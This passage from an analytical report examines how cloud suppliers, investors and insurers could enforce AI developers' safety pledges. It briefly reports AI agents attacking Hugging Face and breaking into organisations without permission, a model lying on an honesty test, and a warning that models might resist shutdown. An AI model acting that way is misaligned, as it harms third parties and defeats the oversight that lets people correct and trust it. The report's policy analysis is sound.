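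Only OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, so a threat from cloud companies would mainly affect those two. One of the clearest breaches so far came from another developer, xAI. In August 2025, it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model made for coding. Whether or not xAI was right, cloud companies would have had little leverage over it because it trained its models largely on its own machines.

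Chip makers could sanction developers that own their hardware, but only by refusing future sales. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and most of its rivals. But TSMC sells to chip designers, who sell to cloud companies, who rent to developers, so it could hurt the whole industry much more easily than it could punish one developer.

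### How long a replacement would take

xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, in 122 days and was proud of its speed, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. That covered only the first 100,000 or so Nvidia chips, and xAI needed about another three months to double the number. Large projects usually take longer. Oracle agreed in 2025 to build data centres for OpenAI under a contract that starts in 2027.

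Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX show how exposed a developer can be to a supplier's withdrawal. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and part of a second site, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. After January 2027, either company can end one agreement with 90 days' notice, and after March it can do the same with the other, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Anthropic could therefore lose this capacity between April and June 2027.

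*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares those dates with Anthropic's other plans. Anthropic has another $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or that one side can end. It expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. If payments roughly follow deliveries, most of the new capacity will arrive well after SpaceX could have left.

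A developer in this position would not have to shut down. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and running its products. If it lost half, it could in principle keep serving customers by stopping research and training. That would be close to the right penalty for a breach that involved training a dangerous model.

A developer that lost a supplier could also try to rent computing power elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. To replace half its capacity, OpenAI would have needed 5% to 7.5% of the world's supply. Other companies were using most of the rest, so it would have had to outbid them. A short-term market exists, in which Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in a single quarter, paying higher prices than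 under its long contracts. A developer with enough money could probably replace part of a lost supply within weeks, but replacing all of it could take a year or more.

### Three customers that lost their suppliers

Cloud and payment companies have cut off customers over their conduct. These cases show what prompts a supplier to act and how much effect a cutoff has, although they did not involve AI developers.

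| Target | Trigger | Time until the cut-off | What happened to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, a social network | The attack on the US Capitol, 6 January 2021 | Five days | Offline for about five weeks |
| Pornhub, a pornography site | A newspaper column, 4 December 2020 | Six days | Deleted most of its videos but stayed in business |
| Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit | A press investigation, 6 August 2025 | Seven weeks | Had reportedly already moved its data |

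For several weeks before the attack on the Capitol, Amazon had been sending Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence. After the attack, Google and Apple removed Parler from their app stores at the height of its popularity, and on 9 January Amazon gave Parler about a day's notice that it would stop hosting the site. Parler sued, but a judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. The site returned in mid-February with a small hosting company, but a new owner closed it in 2023.

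Pornhub restricted uploads four days after the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos of rape and child abuse on the site. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments there on 10 December, and within four days the site had taken down about 10 million videos from unverified users. The site survived because it earned most of its money from advertising, which the card networks did not cut off until 2022.

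Microsoft acted more slowly and had less effect. The *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but an earlier review had found no evidence of misuse, and the company does not normally look at what its customers store. It hired a law firm to investigate and disabled some of the unit's services on 25 September. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings and planned to use Amazon instead. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military.

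The card networks had the most influence because Pornhub had no other way to take card payments, and they lost almost nothing by dropping it. Parler found another host because a social network needs only ordinary servers. A frontier developer would find it much harder than Parler did to replace a supplier, but it is also a far more valuable customer.

### Suppliers with shares in their customers

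When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued these stakes at about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offering price. Amazon also holds notes that could raise its share to 23.6% if it converted them all. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025, though later funding rounds have diluted the stake.

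| Supplier | Shares in developers | Spending that developers have promised it | Competing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic; up to $50 billion pledged to OpenAI in February 2026 | At least $110 billion from Anthropic; about $138 billion from OpenAI | Nova |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion from Anthropic | Gemini |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, as above; a smaller stake in Anthropic | About $250 billion from OpenAI and $31 billion from Anthropic | MAI |
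| Nvidia | Stakes in both | Sells chips, mainly to cloud companies | Nemotron |

The figures for Anthropic's promises come from its filings. The figures for OpenAI's come from company announcements and press reports collected in *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), and some of those figures are upper limits.

The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers and keep a fee. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A cloud company could therefore punish Anthropic by no longer offering Claude, without cutting off its computing power. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft shared these sales equally, each would handle about 15% of Anthropic's revenue. Some customers would buy from Anthropic directly instead, so the loss would be smaller. But a cloud company could stop selling a model within days and resume just as easily.

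In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that conflicts of interest with its suppliers were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It worried that a cloud company might favor its own models or learn too much about Anthropic's business. The same conflicts would make any sanction hard to interpret. If Google cut off Anthropic over a broken pledge, Gemini would gain customers, and Anthropic could plausibly say that was Google's real motive. Rivalry would also increase the antitrust risk.

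### What a cut-off would cost the supplier

Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year over ten years. Amazon could probably rent much of that computing capacity to someone else, so its stake in Anthropic is the bigger concern. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. If a cut-off reduced the price by 20% from the $83 at which Anthropic sold its shares, Amazon would lose about $32 billion on paper, or almost three years of those minimum payments.

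The shares also give Amazon a reason to prevent a disaster, which could reduce their value by much more than 20%. A private warning would protect its investment better than a public punishment. Amazon may therefore be willing to press Anthropic about safety, but other developers would not see this pressure, so it would not deter them.

Oracle has even less freedom, because OpenAI's contract may account for about 45% of its order backlog and it has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. On 4 December 2026, Oracle's shares fell 9.4% after a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its internal plan. Investors worried that OpenAI might not be able to pay, and they would be unlikely to welcome Oracle refusing OpenAI's money.

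SpaceX would also lose heavily by leaving. One customer provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg's source identified that customer as Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reported that Elon Musk has said SpaceX would be willing to take back the capacity, but that he expected the opposite.

If one supplier cut off a developer, others would probably try to replace it. Musk called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026, but three months later SpaceX was renting Anthropic a data centre built to train a competing model. Microsoft reportedly considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over a $50 billion cloud deal that it thought broke its own agreement with OpenAI (Kundu, *Microsoft is threatening to sue Amazon and OpenAI*). Companies that fight over the right to serve a developer are unlikely to cut it off together.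 As with the medieval embargoes, each supplier that left would make staying more profitable for the rest.

### No supplier left after the agent incidents

No supplier is publicly known to have restricted OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, or Anthropic after it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Both companies' business with suppliers continued to grow. Anthropic signed or amended about $245 billion of computing contracts after June, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) from AIStockWire, a newsletter that works from company filings. In November, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, TSMC and three other technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. The same month, Oracle announced that it had all the financing it needed for OpenAI's data centres, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure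 deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

Suppliers may have asked for better safeguards privately. But if they did, the requests did not noticeably delay any of these deals.

Cloud companies may have had the right to go further and suspend OpenAI's account. Their standard terms usually forbid customers to break into other people's systems and allow the company to suspend customers who do. A supplier whose machines ran the agents in July could have argued, without relying on any safety pledge, that OpenAI had broken such a rule, even though the agents were acting without permission.

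But the largest developers negotiate their own contracts, and most of the terms are secret. AIStockWire counted $688 billion in OpenAI contracts with no public information on whether anyone can cancel them. Anthropic can end its main agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. A supplier might have a similar right against Anthropic, but breaking a safety framework would count as a breach only if the contract required Anthropic to follow it. No frontier developer is publicly known to have accepted such a term.

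SpaceX's exit clause is the exception because SpaceX can invoke it without a reason. SpaceX could easily use it over a broken pledge, or against a competitor for commercial reasons. A clause that let the supplier suspend service only after an independent auditor found a breach would be harder to abuse.

A supplier could also refuse to sell a developer more capacity while continuing to provide what it had already sold. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, which means it doubled about every six months. A developer growing at that rate that received nothing new for six months would end up with half the capacity it had planned. This would hurt a developer competing with rivals, but its customers would not suddenly lose service. The threat is weaker once the developer has signed for several years of deliveries, as OpenAI and Anthropic have.

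### The cloud as a checkpoint

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, develops a different proposal, which is to make cloud companies check what their customers do with large amounts of computing power. The companies would have four roles in regulation: protecting AI models and equipment from theft, keeping records of large customers, verifying what those customers are doing, and enforcing the rules by limiting or refusing service.

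Much of the verification would need only information that a cloud company already has. It knows who the customer is, how many chips the customer is using and for how long. Patterns in power use and traffic between chips can help it distinguish training a large model from other work. It can then estimate the size of the job by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in use, and the time.

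President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A customer using 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of full speed would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach that threshold in about 29 days.

Monitoring chip use through cloud companies is best suited to checking a promise to pause. If a developer announced that it had stopped a large training run, its cloud company could see whether thousands of chips had gone idle or moved to different work. This is becoming harder because of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks. During this training, the chips spend much of their time running the model as they would for a customer.

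A cloud company could not detect breaches of many other pledges. Power use cannot show whether a developer ran the tests it promised or released a model that failed them, and the attack on Hugging Face did not depend on an unusually large training run. For breaches like these, the cloud company would need to require an outside auditor's certificate before starting the developer's next big job. The auditor would do the difficult work of checking compliance, and the cloud company could enforce the finding by refusing to run the job.

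Heim and his co-authors recognised that confidentiality would be a serious problem. The problem is worse when the company doing the checking sells a rival model. If Google checked Anthropic, for example, it would learn when Anthropic was training, on what scale and perhaps with what success. A regulator could limit what cloud companies record and who sees it, but it would also need to supervise those companies. It would need to cooperate with other governments too, or developers could move their work abroad.

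Some developers could avoid the checkpoint without going abroad. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would largely be checking themselves. Anthropic has begun leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that other companies operate for it, which could reduce its dependence on traditional cloud companies. A developer could also divide a job among several suppliers so that none saw all of it. A law could require owners of large data centres to report as well, but a voluntary agreement among cloud companies would not cover developers that own their machines.

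### What investors could ask for

Investors can refuse to fund a developer or attach conditions to their money. In April 2026, Amazon made up to $20 billion of a new investment in Anthropic conditional on milestones, according to InterCapital. Passing a safety audit could in principle be such a milestone, but no investor is publicly known to have made a frontier developer's funding conditional on keeping a safety pledge.

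Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whose 2024 argument Gallagher quotes, thought investors would do the opposite, because people who pay for training runs that cost billions of dollars wouldn't tolerate safety promises that reduce their returns. This is probably too sweeping, since some of Anthropic's early backers, such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also fund work on AI risk, and any investor can lose money in a disaster. But the experience with climate policy supports Hermle and Leicht. *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reported that many investors who once pressed companies to disclose their emissions have gone quiet, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its own by August.

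Anthropic can also manage without new investors for some time. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It has since raised another $107 billion from its public offering and the technology companies. A fund that refused to buy in November would have had little effect, but Anthropic may need investors again because it has promised to spend about $900 billion in the coming years.

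Anthropic's public offering gave shareholders little control over the company. Amazon and Google have no votes. Public shareholders have one vote per share, but the co-founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses most of the board. Shareholders who object to a broken pledge can sell their shares, which might lower the price, but they cannot replace the management.

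Shareholders may be able to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of others and a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where it is registered, shareholders can ask a court to enforce that duty only if together they own at least 2% of the company. Once the shares trade on an exchange, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% is $30 billion, so the offering reduced the necessary holding from billions of dollars to $2 million, which many small funds could afford. The case would still be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

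Securities law could be more useful. A public company that makes a false statement about something important to investors may have to compensate them. If Anthropic told investors that it had followed its safety framework when it had not, and its share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders could sue without proving that the model had harmed anyone. A general promise to be careful would give them a much weaker claim.

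Warnings can protect a company from such claims. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes some of Anthropic's warnings, including that models might resist being shut down and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate properly. An investor who bought shares after reading these warnings would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden the danger. The company could still be liable if it described something only as a possibility when it had already happened.

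OpenAI is likely to need investors more. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it has promised suppliers more than $730 billion, about 14 times its recent annualized revenue, and its own public offering is expected in 2027. Before then, large investors could ask it to commit to regular outside audits of its safety framework and to tell shareholders about any breach. They would have to ask before buying shares, because OpenAI would have much less reason to agree once it had their money.

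## Insurers: exclusions, small limits and conditions of cover

Insurers have a stronger reason than customers or cloud companies to care how safely an AI developer behaves, because they pay when it causes harm. They have also long written policy terms together, which US law largely permits. But many are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, whichever developer made the model. The largest developers can also buy so little cover that they could manage without it.

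### How an insurer can discipline a client

An insurer can charge careful clients less, or make a client pay the first part of every loss. It can require safety measures as a condition of the policy and inspect the client to check on them. If the client doesn't cooperate, the insurer can refuse to renew the policy or pay a claim.

Insurers need these tools partly because insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that a client that expects somebody else to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one. In Trout's model in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts improve the client's behaviour by more than the cover worsens it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research.

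Legal scholars disagree about how often insurance has this effect. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can act as private regulators. They pointed out that an insurer does much of a regulator's work when it decides which safety measures are worthwhile, and much of a court's work when it decides who caused an accident. Insurers have also enforced private safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws.

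*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives several historical examples of insurers assessing risks and trying to reduce them. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a nuclear reactor would have a serious incident about once in 400 years of operation, or one every four years across a hundred reactors. A government report estimated once in 20,000 years of operation, and the insurers' figure proved much closer.

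Both examples are encouraging, but insurers were not the only influence. Factory machinery improved over those two decades, and nuclear operators also answered to a government regulator that could close them down.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 against relying on insurers to regulate their clients. They collected examples of insurers that charged too little to win business, failed to coordinate, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff later studied cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. They concluded that insurers had competed on price more than on security, and had arguably helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransom payments.

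Cyber insurers sometimes made it harder for clients to learn from an attack. After a breach, some provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. This protected the insurer from a lawsuit but left the client less able to prevent another breach.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They used to rely on an annual questionnaire, but many now scan their clients' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. This fairly answers the charge that insurers cannot monitor software, but the improvement took more than twenty years, and AI models change much faster than that.

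### What a higher premium would cost a developer

Insurers price risk, so a broken pledge matters to them only if it makes claims more likely or larger. They would have had little reason to raise xAI's premium for publishing its safety framework late, but more reason to raise OpenAI's after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Even then, the extra charge depends on how much cover the developer buys. Suppose that skipping a safety test raises the yearly chance of a loss that uses up the whole policy from 1% to 3%. An insurer that charges only for expected claims would add 2% of the policy limit to the yearly premium:

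| Policy limit | Extra premium per year |
|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million |
| $300 million | $6 million |
| $20 billion | $400 million |
| $75 billion | $1.5 billion |

In the earlier example, a developer with revenue of $10 billion a quarter gained at least $1.5 billion by releasing a model three months early. The higher premium would cancel that gain within a year only if the developer had at least $75 billion of cover. At $300 million of cover, the increase would be negligible.

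A small limit also weakens the insurer's interest in preventing a catastrophe. An insurer that has sold $50 million of cover loses the same $50 million whether the accident costs $50 million or $50 billion. It therefore has a reason to prevent the common, moderate accidents that produce most claims, but little reason to spend money on preventing a much rarer catastrophe. Trout thinks insurers could do the most good by preventing catastrophes, because developers are most likely to neglect them, but he accepts that insurers must first have large sums at stake.

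### The standard exclusions

Most business policies don't mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never priced. The industry calls this silent cover. According to the insurance broker Aon, more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for US insurers. Its three optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, images or other content, became available in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's description of them.

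| Form | Cover it changes | Losses it removes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes harms such as defamation. If a shop's chatbot falsely accused a customer of theft, either of the first two forms could leave the shop to pay the damages itself. If a company sold a device whose AI gave instructions that injured somebody, the first or third form could apply, depending on the policy.

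More than 60 insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI losses, mostly using the ISO forms. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April 2026. W.R. Berkley wrote its own, much broader exclusion, which applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could therefore lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in the complaint.

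Insurers have withdrawn less than the filings suggest, because many may never use the forms. AIG adopts ISO's standard wording automatically, a spokesman said, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report. AIG has also said it has no current plans to apply the exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the forms until policies came up for renewal.

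### Why the exclusions are not a sanction

ISO maintains common forms that each insurer can adopt without promising the others anything, so insurers can coordinate where most groups of AI customers could not. Adopting the forms this way is far from a boycott. Under *Hartford Fire*, even an agreement among insurers on the wording would not by itself be a boycott.

But a business loses the same cover whether its model comes from a developer with a perfect safety record or from the worst offender. Developers therefore gain nothing by keeping their pledges, and they can do nothing to bring the cover back. Insurers were also not reacting to a breach. On 10 July 2026, the day before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

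The exclusions also mainly affect the developers' customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers have similar terms. A hospital whose AI system injures a patient may recover little from the developer and, if its own insurance policy excludes AI, nothing from its insurer. The hospital might then buy less AI, but it would have no reason to choose one developer over another.

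Insurers could change this by making the exclusion conditional, for example by restoring cover when the model came from a developer whose safety framework had recently passed an independent audit. The hospital would then have its own financial reason to avoid a developer that failed, much as Greif's merchants saved on wages by not hiring agents who had cheated. If AI cover cost $200,000 a year with an audited developer and $500,000 with any other, the hospital would save $300,000 a year by choosing the audited one. A saving of that size would influence a new purchase, but it would not persuade a software company to switch to a weaker model if the switch would lose it $2 million a year.

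The difference in price would last only if developers that fail audits cause more claims. Otherwise a rival insurer could ignore the audit, charge everybody $200,000 and take the business. Competition is already weakening the blanket exclusions. In October 2026 the largest insurance broker, Marsh, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. An article in National Law Review pointed out that some insurers will prefer to charge for AI risk that others refuse.

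### Small limits and large liabilities

Frontier developers have ordinary business insurance, but they can't buy nearly enough cover for the harm their models might do. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of such cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

| What the figure measures | Amount |
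|---|---|
| Armilla's limit for one client | Up to $25 million |
| Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models | Up to $50 million |
| AIUC's limit for one client | Up to $50 million |
| OpenAI's cover for new AI risks, as reported in October 2025 | Up to $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors | $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | $131.7 billion |
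| Specialist insurers' estimate of the biggest AI companies' potential liabilities | Tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars |

OpenAI's figure comes from unnamed sources and may be out of date. Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable one.

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity (quoted by National Law Review). The company also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Insurers and brokers have independently described the same shortage, so the warning is more than a legal formality.

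According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the prospectus also disclosed indemnities, or promises to cover other parties' losses, with no upper limit. These are especially hard to insure because the insurer cannot tell how much it might have to pay. Anthropic's insurance for its directors and officers was also becoming more expensive, but that need not reflect concern about its models, since such cover usually costs more when a company goes public.

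Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose pirated books it had used. CSIS described the company as paying from its own funds. The case concerned copyright, not a safety pledge, but it shows that Anthropic can survive a loss five times as large as OpenAI's reported cover.

Insurers keep their limits low mainly because one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer that covers a thousand warehouses against fire can expect only a few to burn in any year. If it covers a thousand companies that all use the same AI model, a single defect could harm them all in the same week. Covering more of these companies would increase the insurer's possible losses without spreading the risk.

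Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that such worries would prove exaggerated. Insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expected a separate AI market to develop as the cyber market had. They may be right about ordinary business uses, but insurers would have to raise today's limits many times over before a threat to withdraw cover put much pressure on frontier developers.

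### Would losing cover stop a developer?

Losing a $300 million policy would not by itself force Anthropic to delay a model. The company could replace the policy with less than 0.25% of the money it held in June 2026, although much of that money will go to its suppliers, and a disaster that frightened investors might make it hard to raise more.

A large company can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft have captives, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. The parent puts in the money and bears the losses, so a captive has little independence and cannot credibly threaten to withdraw cover. If ordinary insurers all refused to cover a developer that broke a pledge, its captive could quickly insure it instead.

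Refusing insurance is much more effective when a third party requires the insurance. CSIS describes how the United States and its allies cut Iran's oil exports in 2012 by stopping insurers from covering the tankers. Nearly all major oil ports refused ships without liability insurance, so most owners would not carry Iranian oil.

Insurers lost $32.5 billion from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then restricted or stopped cover for terrorism. Banks often required that cover before they would lend, so major building projects stalled until the government stepped in.

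Frontier developers face no comparable requirement before they train or release a model. Their customers and lenders could ask for proof of cover, as many businesses already do with smaller suppliers. Start-ups that sell AI tools are more vulnerable to pressure from insurers because a wary customer may not sign a contract without that proof. A large customer could also ask OpenAI for it, but would have to accept a limit far below the cost of the harm it was worried about.

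Insurance for directors and officers could have more influence, because it protects the people who decide whether to keep a pledge. Without it, they might have to pay some legal claims themselves if the company could not or would not. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could use this cover to strengthen a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors. This could persuade directors to fix problems, but also to discourage reports. An insurer would do better to withhold cover from directors who concealed or ignored a problem.

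### Cover that depends on conduct

A few insurers make AI cover depend on how a client behaves. AIUC, co-founded by former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, insures companies that meet its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Outside evaluators test the agents every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a policyholder in February 2026. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors insure unusual risks, backs AIUC.

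Armilla, also backed by Lloyd's investors, covers losses when an AI system performs badly or invents facts. Munich Re agrees an acceptable error rate with the client and pays if the system exceeds it. Testudo covers companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. Beazley, an established insurer, asks clients structured questions about how they manage AI before it will cover them.

These insurers mostly check whether a particular system works reliably for a particular purpose. A frontier developer's safety framework covers different dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A voice assistant could pass every quarterly test even if the developer of its underlying model had skipped the tests it promised. No insurer has publicly made a policy conditional on a developer keeping to its safety framework.

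An insurer could do this without a new product, because underwriters already ask AI companies for evidence of how they manage risk. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, discusses insurers' requests for model cards, evaluation results, records of bias tests and descriptions of how people supervise a system. If the policy incorporates the company's answers, an insurer may be able to refuse a claim because one of them was false.

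Suppose a developer tells its insurer that it completes every test in its safety framework before releasing a model. It then skips one, and the model causes harm. The insurer could refuse to pay, leaving the developer without cover when it needed it. The pledge would then be a term of cover that the insurer had a financial reason to enforce.

Halbreich advises policyholders to ask that an untrue answer count against them only if it was important and the person who gave it knew it was false. He also notes that a risk manager can more easily confirm that a company has a policy than that everybody follows it. A developer that took this advice would tell the insurer that it had a safety framework but would not promise that it had followed it. An insurer that wanted to enforce the framework would have to insist on that promise, and a developer that could do without the cover might refuse.

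Refusing a claim is also a crude way to punish a developer, because the people the developer harmed may go uncompensated if it runs out of money. An insurer could instead pay them and then recover the money from the developer, as some compulsory motor insurance schemes allow when a driver has broken the policy's terms.

Insurers still know less about the models than the developers do. For example, Anthropic has restricted access to its most capable hacking model, and the broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Testing a model through its ordinary interface would not show what happened during training or in an internal trial, so an insurer that wanted to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face would need access to the developer's laboratory.

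### Compulsory insurance and an industry mutual

A law that forbade AI developers to operate without insurance could make losing it a serious threat. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. A developer would then need an insurer's approval to operate, and an insurer that doubted the developer's safety could in effect stop it by refusing cover.

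Trout thinks whether such a law helped would depend on its details. A broad requirement to insure every AI risk could produce shallow policies and routine paperwork. He would instead require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, and would not let them use captives. He prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the developers would own together. American nuclear operators already use one for some of their risks.

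A mutual would give developers a financial reason to watch each other. If five developers owned one in equal shares and it paid $10 billion for an accident at one of them, each of the other four would bear $2 billion. Developers would also understand the tests better than any outside insurer. But Trout suggests that developers form the mutual voluntarily, so a member could leave to avoid the cost if it found cover elsewhere or the law let it go without. Even so, a mutual is probably the closest modern equivalent of a merchant guild among the insurance proposals.

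A mutual would also tend to protect its members, as guilds do. By July 2026, four of the leading developers had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. If the same companies ran the mutual, they might agree on a standard that all of them could easily meet. Trout points out that no single member would control the board, but this is little protection if the members share an interest in weak rules. A mutual would need independent directors, or a regulator that set the minimum standard.

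Antitrust law would also limit the mutual's power. Insurers' partial exemption from that law does not cover boycotts, and Trout acknowledges that a mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. An expelled member would argue that its rivals had used a safety rule to put it out of business. The mutual would have a much better defence if an independent auditor had found the breach and the law specified the consequences.

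If developers would not form a mutual, Trout's alternative is a dedicated pool that ordinary insurers would more or less have to provide. This would ensure that developers could get cover, but it would weaken the insurers' veto, because a pool that must accept every developer can raise the price and impose conditions but can't turn one away. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to make insurance available to every developer or allow developers to lose it. They could combine the two by guaranteeing cover only to developers that had passed an independent audit.

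Requiring Anthropic to carry $20 billion of cover would add little to what it could pay victims today, since it has over six times that sum in cash and short-term investments. It would still protect victims if the company later spent the money or collapsed. The main immediate benefit would be inspection, because insurers with $20 billion at risk would have good reason to examine the developer closely and could afford to do so.

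### Who should be liable

Insurance covers only what a client would otherwise have to pay, so its effect depends on liability law. In many cases a victim must prove that the developer was careless. Insurers may then find it cheaper to contest the evidence than to make the model safer.

Trout favours no-fault liability for certain catastrophes, under which a developer would pay for the harm whether or not it had been careless. Insurers would then save less by arguing about blame and more by preventing accidents, as he believes happened with workplace injuries. But this rule would also make AI more expensive and could discourage useful products, so he would limit it to the most dangerous events.

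In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. Sellers (2026) suggested in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic's position on liability might matter most to insurers. That would make sense, because mandatory checks could help insurers identify careful developers, but liability law determines how much they would have to pay for a careless one.

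Clearer liability would not by itself punish a broken pledge. If a developer skipped a promised test and nothing went wrong, nobody would have a claim. Insurers might still raise the developer's premium or demand the test, since they would have to pay if something went wrong next time.

### A government backstop

Private insurers may never offer enough cover for the worst accidents, so several proposals would have the government pay for losses above a certain amount. A July 2026 report by 37 authors from AIUC, insurers, research groups, Anthropic and OpenAI sketched a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made private insurance for American nuclear plants possible. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses. A pool funded by the industry, in the low tens of billions of dollars, would pay next, and the government would cover any losses beyond that.

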